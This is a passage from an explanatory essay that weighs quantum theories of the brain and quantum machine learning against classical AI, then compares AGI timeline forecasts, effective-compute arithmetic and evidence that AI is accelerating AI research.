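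Other estimates fall in between. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, arrive at about 10⁻⁶ seconds by treating the inside of the microtubule as a cavity that traps electromagnetic waves. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) notes that estimates for the same proposal span twelve orders of magnitude because they depend on disputed details of the microtubule and its surroundings. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) questions Tegmark's assumption that the surroundings immediately lose all trace of earlier interactions. The assumption is accurate enough in the fluid inside neurons for his result to hold there, but it may be false around microtubules, in which case his figure would not be an upper limit for them. The paper doesn't claim that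 useful superpositions exist in microtubules.

The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed a different location, the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, whose surroundings barely affect a property called spin. He estimated that these spins could stay coherent for about a second in solution and about a day inside a particular cluster of calcium and phosphate. Those times are far longer than Tegmark's figures, but the isolation that protects the spins also makes it difficult for them to influence a neuron.

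### Anaesthetics, light and xenon

If Orch OR is right, anaesthetics should cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) argues that the evidence favours this. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, rats given a microtubule-stabilising drug before an anaesthetic gas took about a minute longer to lose consciousness. This is some evidence that microtubules matter in anaesthesia. But microtubules also carry supplies around the neuron, so the result doesn't show that anything quantum is involved.

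Experiments with light do show quantum effects. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light, and researchers have found that networks of tryptophan in microtubules can emit light collectively at room temperature. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that anaesthetics reduce the distance absorbed energy travels through these networks from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 or 5.8, depending on the drug. Even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit (8 nanometres). In the simulations of *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026), coherence spread across a perfectly regular microtubule but broke up into small patches once the model included realistic disorder. The simulated processes last picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and are far from a computation that involves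 a thousand neurons.

The most direct claim comes from two researchers who reported signs of quantum entanglement in people's brains during MRI scans. The signal was related to wakefulness and short-term memory. *Conscious active inference II*, which favours the quantum interpretation, acknowledges that another scientist has challenged it.

Xenon may provide a cleaner test. It is an anaesthetic, and its isotopes are chemically almost identical but differ in nuclear spin. The Allen Institute's *quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* reports that in 2018 researchers in China found that four isotopes had different effects on mice. Spiropulu and Neven mention unpublished data consistent with this finding. Isotopes also differ slightly in mass, so experimenters still have to show that spin is responsible. Even if it is, spin could affect how an anaesthetic works without the brain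 using quantum computation to think. According to the Allen Institute article, most researchers remain sceptical of quantum theories of consciousness.

### What a quantum brain would mean for machines

If the brain performs ordinary quantum computations, engineers could build a quantum computer to do the same, and a classical computer could simulate it, though perhaps too slowly to be practical. If Penrose is right that the brain uses a process beyond any Turing machine, a standard quantum computer wouldn't be enough, because a Turing machine can simulate one. Engineers would need a device that used the new physics he proposes. Orch OR doesn't rule out such a device, since nothing in it implies that only living cells can make use of gravitational collapse.

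People also show few signs of quantum ability. Quantum computers should be extremely good at factoring large numbers, which people do badly.

In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven and his colleagues present a separate theory that conscious experience arises whenever a superposition forms. They hope eventually to link a human brain to a quantum computer and see whether the person's experience expands, but Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness* calls that experiment purely conceptual. The theory is about conscious experience and does not limit what a classical machine can do.

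### The case for quantum AI

In 2020 Peter Chapman, then head of the quantum computer company IonQ, said that "it's likely Strong AI isn't classical". He argued that the brain is electrochemical and that ordinary computers couldn't simulate the chemistry of its neurons even after a million more years of Moore's law. In The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO*, he also complained that artificial neural networks had achieved very little, a complaint that their later progress has weakened. His argument assumes that AI has to reproduce the brain's chemistry, and he admitted that he hadn't studied machine learning enough to know whether quantum computers would help with it.

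Spiropulu and Neven make a more careful case. They predict that AI will have merged with quantum computing by around the middle of the century, a hundred years after the field of AI began. Their most general argument is that physics determines which operations a computer can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations available. This may well be true, but human-level AI may not need those operations.

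They also describe an algorithm that could greatly reduce the cost of training. Suppose a network has n weights and trains on n examples, going through them t times. Ordinary training takes about t × n² steps, while the quantum algorithm would take about

n + t × log n.

For a network with a trillion weights and ten passes over the data, conventional training takes 10²⁵ steps, while the quantum algorithm takes little more than 10¹². Nearly all of the quantum algorithm's steps go into loading the data, which can then be reused to train other networks. But the algorithm applies only to certain very wide networks, and nobody has built the memory it requires.

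### A limit that all computers share

Grabowska and Gunia argued in 2024 that quantum computers are not a route to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. They reason that superintelligence depends on growth in computing power, and that quantum computers can't contribute because physics limits the power of every computer. They particularly emphasize the problems Turing proved unsolvable, which quantum computers can't solve either.

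The conclusion doesn't follow, because a limit that applies to all computers would make quantum computers useless for this purpose only if classical machines had already reached it or superintelligence had to go beyond it. Classical chips are still far from the physical limits on computation. Grabowska and Gunia think that a runaway growth in intelligence would require solving unsolvable problems, but they don't show why. An AI could far surpass human scientists without solving such problems, which include determining whether any given program will stop.

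Their more modest conclusion, that there is no good evidence quantum computers would produce such a breakthrough, is easier to defend. They point out, for example, that quantum algorithms can speed up an AI's decisions when it learns by trial and error, but the AI still has to wait for the results of its actions. A robot that needs a million attempts at a task, each taking ten seconds, will spend nearly four months practising however fast its computer is.

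### Getting data in and answers out

The best-known quantum speed-up for machine learning is an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves systems of linear equations, written

Ax = b,

where A is a table of known numbers, b is a list of N known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. Many learning methods, such as fitting a line to data, come down to equations of this form. A classical computer needs at least N steps just to write down x. The quantum algorithm stores b in the amplitudes of about log₂ N qubits, so 30 qubits are enough for a billion numbers, and then transforms those amplitudes into x. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of N. Harrow and his colleagues also showed that no classical algorithm can match this in general, unless classical computers can efficiently simulate quantum ones.

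But the answer, x, is also stored in the amplitudes. A measurement gives one position in the list at random, with larger entries more likely, so reading all of x would take at least N runs. The algorithm is therefore useful only for getting a summary of x, such as how similar it is to another list. The table A must also have a convenient structure, and small errors in b must not cause large errors in x.

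Loading b is a problem too. Reading a billion numbers from ordinary memory takes a billion steps, which can cancel the whole advantage. Researchers hope to avoid this with quantum random-access memory, or QRAM, which could look up many entries in superposition. The standard design needs at least one quantum switch per entry. Spiropulu and Neven call large-scale QRAM "still aspirational" and say it remains an open question how to protect it from errors with reasonable overhead.

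In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas, found another weakness. Two researchers had designed a quantum algorithm that recommends products to customers and seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. Tang set out to prove that no classical algorithm could match it and instead found one that nearly did. She noticed that the quantum algorithm relied on data stored in a special way that could also help a classical computer. Suppose the data are the numbers 3 and 4. As amplitudes they become 0.6 and 0.8, and a measurement picks the first with probability 0.36 and the second with probability 0.64. A classical program can make the same random choice if it has stored the squares of the numbers and the sum of those squares. When a few underlying patterns explain most of the data, as a few kinds of taste may explain most purchases, a modest number of these random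 choices is enough to make a recommendation.

Tang and others extended the method to several more learning tasks. The quantum algorithms for these tasks may still be faster, but not exponentially. Tang's method works only for tables with a few dominant patterns, so in many cases it doesn't rule out an exponential speedup from the algorithm of Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd.

### Landscapes too flat to learn from

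Another approach is to train the adjustable settings of a quantum circuit much as developers train a network's weights, using an ordinary computer to make the corrections. This needs little data and can run on small machines, but in 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google found that it often fails for large circuits. In a typical random circuit, changing a setting affects the error by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. Researchers call this problem a barren plateau.

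With 100 qubits, the typical slope might be about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵. Each run of the circuit gives a random result, so the user has to average many runs to detect a small slope. The number of runs needed is about one over the slope squared, which here is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At a million runs a second, that would take more than a million times the age of the universe.

Designers can avoid plateaus by giving the circuit more structure. But in a 2025 paper, Marco Cerezo and colleagues collected evidence that the structure that makes these circuits trainable often also lets a classical computer simulate them, sometimes after a few initial measurements on a quantum machine. They don't claim this is always true, and a well-chosen starting point might still make a useful circuit trainable.

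The best-established advantage of quantum computers in machine learning is for data that are themselves quantum. In 2022 Google and several universities showed that a machine that can store quantum states and process them together can learn some of their properties from exponentially fewer examples than one that measures each state separately. The proof doesn't depend on assumptions about which problems are computationally hard. This advantage could matter a good deal for sensors and physics experiments, but it doesn't apply to text and photographs, which aren't quantum data.

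A 2026 method called quantum oracle sketching does work on ordinary data. Each item slightly rotates a quantum state as it arrives, and the quantum computer uses the final state to classify or simplify the data. Spiropulu and Neven, whose laboratory took part in the work, say it offers an exponential advantage over classical machines with too little memory. The quantum computer still has to read every item, so the method saves memory more than time and is less useful to a data centre with enough memory.

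Google also announced in October 2025 that its Willow chip had calculated how information spreads through a quantum system much faster than a supercomputer could. Spiropulu and Neven consider the algorithm relevant to AI because it could help work out the structure of molecules, and they call it the first such algorithm on which a quantum computer has beaten classical supercomputers. Orzel, responding to the publicity, writes that the science of quantum computing and AI have basically nothing to do with each other. A quantum computer could run any ordinary program, he writes, but so could a bag of pennies with rules for flipping them. Google's result could well help an AI that studies molecules and still be no use for running a language model.

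Spiropulu and Neven say nobody yet knows whether quantum computing's theoretical advantages matter in practice, because researchers mostly find out what works in machine learning by trial and error, and quantum computers are still too small for the trials.

### Quantum machines in 2026

Physical qubits make too many errors for long calculations, so engineers combine several into a single, more reliable "logical" qubit. The table compares two recent machines with estimates of what useful calculations would need.

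| | Logical qubits | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Willow (2024) | 1 | 101 |
| Quantinuum's Helios (2025) | 48 | 98 |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit number (2025 estimate) | about 1,400 | just under 1 million |
| Modelling the enzyme part FeMoco (2021 estimate) | about 2,100 | about 4 million |

Helios has more logical qubits per physical qubit because its physical qubits make fewer errors and it protects each logical qubit less heavily. Willow's logical qubit failed about once in 700 rounds of error correction. Factoring would need several billion demanding operations in a row, so the error rate would have to be millions of times lower.

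Progress has been quick, though. Grabowska and Gunia cited a 2023 experiment in which Google added 32 qubits and reduced the error rate by less than 4 per cent. On Google's Willow chip, each increase in the size of the error-correcting code cut the error rate by more than half. The estimated number of physical qubits needed for factoring has also fallen from its 2019 level of 20 million. Useful simulations of molecules may therefore be possible within years, but training a large network on a quantum computer would also require a huge QRAM, which is much further away.

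The most capable AI systems run on classical chips. Astra's results in ARC Prize's games and Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof needed no quantum computer. This doesn't prove that classical chips can supply every ability AI still lacks, but the remaining weaknesses, such as unreliable long-term memory and clumsy physical work, don't resemble the problems on which quantum computers have a known advantage. And if Tegmark is right that the brain is a classical machine, people already have these missing abilities without quantum computation.

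Quantum computers currently depend on AI more than the reverse. Google's AlphaQubit, a transformer that works out which errors have probably occurred in a quantum chip, made fewer mistakes than the best human-designed methods.

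## When AGI is expected, and how much depends on hardware or software

If AGI doesn't require quantum computers, when it arrives depends on how fast ordinary chips and software improve. Forecasters have given dates from 2027 to nearly the end of the century, but they weren't all predicting the same thing.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2042. However, respondents answered in December 2024, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading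 AI companies, which now publish less.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave the same probability and a median of 2047.

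Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who takes part. Sarma and colleagues report that its median forecast for the arrival of AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. By late July the median had moved to October 2032. To qualify as AGI, a single system must pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car.

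The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

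| Forecasters | Asked | Milestone | Condition | Even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | Same | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than most top professionals at desk work | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050 |
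| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a robotic one | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |

### Conditions and definitions

The panel's median of 2050 doesn't mean that the experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. They gave that year on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Combining the two answers gives

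0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The panel's 75 per cent year is 2065, which corresponds to a 60 per cent chance overall, so the unconditional date for an even chance is probably in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.)

The remaining 20 per cent includes the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100, and that it arrives earlier but the panel can't agree that it has, so it isn't the probability that AGI is impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report from the same project because of a question of this type, which asked people to predict what the panel would conclude and not simply to give their own beliefs.

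Few surveys ask directly whether AGI is possible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports one that did, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of 103 AI researchers, four (3.9 per cent) said that nobody can build AGI, while 22.3 per cent said it already exists. The sample is far too small for precise conclusions, but it seems that few researchers think AGI is impossible.

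Differing definitions explain a good deal of the spread in predicted dates. In AI Impacts' survey, the median date for automating every occupation was 56 years later than the median for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, though the two sound almost the same. Respondents may think of customers, laws and physical skills such as surgery when asked about occupations, but overlook them when asked about tasks. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, but it suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view.

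Some forecasters predict what AI will be able to do, and others predict what employers will use it for. Scott Alexander, a writer who follows the field closely, separates the two in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives AI a 25 per cent chance of being intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and an even chance by 2034. He thinks it's as likely as not that AI will take another ten years or more to actually do half of them. Sarma and colleagues draw a parallel with American factories, which became much more productive as a sector only two to four decades after they first adopted electricity.

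Forecasters would still disagree to some extent if they all used the same definition. The AI Futures Project's standard for automating white-collar work is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, since it requires AI to beat top experts. Yet the project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, while the answers from the institute's panel imply only about 20 per cent by 2039. The panel answered before the new evidence of November 2026, but its members would have to revise their estimates a great deal to agree with the project.

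### How the dates have moved

The median forecast in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in the latest survey, with most of the change between 2022 and 2023. In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. This looks less like steady progress towards an accurate forecast when compared with an older survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that researchers in 2012 and 2013 already gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. That survey's definition was easier to satisfy, because machines only had to match a typical human in most professions.

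Sarma and colleagues mention a suspicion, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

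Recent short-term forecasts have mostly been too cautious. The institute's panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This gives some reason to move a forecast of 2050 earlier, though underestimating one benchmark for a few months doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

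### Biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra produced the most influential forecast based on the brain. She forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then worked out when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

For some of her estimates, she imagined a network that does about as much computation as the brain. The cost of training depends on how many examples the network needs and how long each one lasts before it shows whether the network did well. In round numbers, a network that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and needs 10¹⁵ one-second examples would take

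10¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 1 = 10³¹ FLOP.

If each example lasted a million seconds, or about twelve days, the total would be 10³⁷ FLOP. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, while running a company may not show results for years. Nobody knew which kind of example would be necessary, so Cotra gave weight to several possibilities. She also included the computation one brain performs in a lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP before any adjustment, and the computation all nervous systems performed over evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

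She then assumed that chips would get cheaper, developers would spend more, and better algorithms would halve the required computing every two to three years. This gave a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses with newer data give dates around 2030. Much of the change comes from faster progress in algorithms and faster growth in computing than she had assumed, and little of it has to do with the brain itself.

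Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to what an artificial system needs, because the two may work very differently. This is a strong objection to any precise date, but Cotra's range covered seventeen powers of ten, so she hardly treated the brain as an exact guide. Her model also made clear which assumptions a critic had to dispute. Its weakness is that, with such a wide range, the date depends mostly on how one weights the possibilities.

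### Extrapolating from time horizons

Many newer forecasts start from what AI systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, gives models software tasks that it has also given to human experts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this puts very different tests on one scale, from jobs that take a programmer a second to research problems that take a full working day. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In one form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

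P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. The horizon refers to the length of the task, not how long the model works, so a model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

METR first found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase per year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the increase after METR's January 2026 update at tenfold per year. The AI Futures Project used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in its April forecast.

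Claude Mythos has an 80 per cent horizon of about 3.1 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 5.75 doublings more. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a month of work in spring 2028, and if it doubled every seven months, in autumn 2029. At those rates, it would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. The median expert on the institute's panel expected an eight-hour horizon only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, so the panel evidently expected progress to slow sharply.

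The starting point for this arithmetic is itself uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50 per cent horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes but its 80 per cent horizon as only 27 minutes. This large gap means the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR had so few long tasks that the upper end of its estimated range was above 20 hours, which it considered probably noise.

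It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean for AGI. The tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to score, whereas much office work depends on knowing colleagues, customers and what happened last year. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A model that matches a capable newcomer on a four-hour task may therefore match an experienced employee only on one that takes less than an hour. Second Thoughts concluded in 2025 that the trend was evidence against the most aggressive AGI forecasts but otherwise revealed little about AGI. The trend has since become much steeper, which weakens the evidence against those forecasts but does not make the trend more informative about AGI.

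The AI Futures Project has similar doubts about its own earlier method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say nobody knows which time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubled every six months, they would be nine times as fast after two years. This avoids having to choose a horizon, but it depends on the present speed-up, which is also hard to measure.

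### Effective compute

To compare hardware with software, forecasters use effective compute. It is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

E = C × A.

C is the number of FLOP used to train a model, and A measures how efficiently training uses FLOP relative to a base year. If a new training method matches the base-year result with a third of the FLOP, A is 3.

Suppose that physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms get three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes

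ln 1000 / ln 15 ≈ 2.6 years.

If physical compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, it takes

ln 1000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years.

On these assumptions, even a complete halt in hardware growth would delay AGI but not prevent it. If a thousandfold gain in effective compute were enough for AGI, the halt would move a forecast made at the end of 2026 from mid-2029 to early 2033.

Both results depend on how fast algorithms improve. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. The table uses Ho's range and the threefold rate from the example.

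| Yearly gain from algorithms | A thousandfold gain if compute grows fivefold a year | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 years | 11.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 5.3 times | 2.1 years | 4.1 years |

Uncertainty about algorithms changes the estimated arrival date of AGI by only a year if hardware keeps growing quickly, but by nearly eight years if hardware growth stops. So people who agree with Dettmers that chips have little room left to improve can still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

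### Whether the two can be separated

The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if computing power stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt this. Earlier work had implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important inventions from small models one at a time to measure how much each had contributed. Together, these inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Other inventions from the literature added less than another factor of ten, so the total gain was less than 100-fold.

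Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. Before the transformer, many language models used the LSTM, a network that reads a text one item at a time. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computing. By extending that trend, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

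Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that its advantage grows tenfold whenever computing grows ten-thousandfold. With the same code, it would be 100 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP and 1,000 times as efficient at 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who multiplies C by A would record the growing advantage as progress in algorithms, although it came from buying more chips.

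If computing power stopped growing, developers would keep the advantages of the scale they had reached, but existing designs would stop gaining from further growth. Developers might also miss designs that are better only at a larger scale. The 6.3 years in the example is therefore probably too short. It is hard to say by how much, because algorithms have improved while the computing available for experiments grew enormously, and nobody has observed what happens when it stays fixed. One reason Alexander gives for his later dates is that he expects computing to become scarce around 2028 and thinks algorithmic progress may depend on it more than he had assumed.

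Recent progress has also involved both new software and more computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that on three of four measures of ability, "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fit a separate trend that is two to three times faster. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Training with rewards, a change in software, was part of this, but developers also began using much more computing for that training and for each answer. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable share of total computing, because developers can't keep increasing that share forever.

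### AI research done by AI

Software might still improve quickly without more chips if AI did the research. Better algorithms would let each AI researcher run on less computing power, so a company could run more of them on the same chips, and they would find further improvements sooner.

Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of its software takes twelve months and doubles the number of AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months. In the accelerating case, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within four years, so something it leaves out would have to stop the process before then.

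It leaves out the chips that experiments need. A thousand new researchers may have a thousand ideas about how to train a network, but they can't test them all if the computers are busy. Economists describe this with a formula such as

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is research output, L is the work researchers do, K is the computing available for experiments, and ρ shows how well one can replace the other. Suppose that L rises from 1 to 12 while K stays at 1. With ρ = 0.5, researchers can largely make up for scarce computing by choosing experiments well, and output rises about fivefold. With ρ = −1, it rises only 1.8 times, and even unlimited research work could never do more than double it.

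In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research work can replace computing, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, it could do so quite well. When they accounted for experiments on leading AI models getting larger as those models do, research work and computing instead looked like complements that are needed together. The data are too limited to show which result is right, because they cover few companies, and those companies' staff and computing both grew throughout the period.

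Better evidence has started to come from inside the companies. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from the use of AI. Since the acceleration is the 0.9 above the old rate, this implies that AI made progress about

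1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. That largely answers a doubt Todd raised earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which suggested that Claude Mythos looked like a leap because of an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute. The finding supports the view that AI can speed up software progress. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing while METR watched, so the result doesn't show how fast the software would have improved on a fixed number of chips.

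The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the new rate look faster. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The stronger result depends on unreleased models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

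KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thinks Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts many of METR's conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he notes that METR found AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

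The companies' own figures are larger. Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic also rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings.

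In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

If both the polls and METR's estimate were right, people who worked 12 times as fast would have produced only 1.7 times as much progress. That is close to the 1.8 in the pessimistic version of the formula above, where computing is the bottleneck. But the same gap would appear if employees overestimated their productivity, so it isn't good evidence of a bottleneck. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this because it changed its mind several times during the study.

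The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of METR's report. Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they restricted their main model to cases that match METR's estimate, its median was February 2027. But less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They say they don't know why the model was wrong. It may have predicted every stage too late, or it may have misjudged how early AI starts to help but been right about when AI can take over.

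In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below one half, and thinks some people are overreacting. Such a system would qualify as AGI only under some definitions, since it would still have to produce a system that can do everybody else's job.

### What sceptics think is missing

All these extrapolations assume that present methods, or improvements that researchers find along the way, will lead to AGI. In the survey of researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4 per cent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 per cent that current methods might be enough, and 19.4 per cent that they are enough.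 The respondents and questions differed, so the two surveys don't show that opinion has shifted. They also don't imply that AGI is far off, since a breakthrough could come next year, and AI may help to find it.

Yann LeCun has the most specific proposal for what to build instead. He argues that a model which writes one token at a time will go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens is good with probability

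(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a fatal error at each token, it gets through a thousand-token answer without one only 37 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. But reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and the growth in time horizons would be hard to explain if they couldn't.

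His argument about data is more persuasive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, and the child has learned how objects move and fall without reading any of it. He wants machines to learn from video in a similar way. His design predicts an abstract description of what will happen next rather than every pixel, because details such as the movement of each leaf are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. The machine could then plan by imagining the results of different actions. People who are blind from birth are just as intelligent with far less visual data, so the quantity of data can't be the whole explanation. Still, the argument is consistent with AI being much more advanced in mathematics than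 in housework.

LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. That overlaps with many of the forecasts above, and he is more sceptical about the method than the date.

Gary Marcus also thinks AGI is possible and that language models won't be enough. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and with models of the world that a program can inspect and update. His bet with Miles Brundage runs until the end of 2027. The Riemann proof gives his view some support, because Claude's work with Alpöge became convincing only after Lean, a program made of explicit rules, had checked it. But the proof also suggests developers can supply the missing part by giving a language model ordinary tools, without inventing a new kind of AI.

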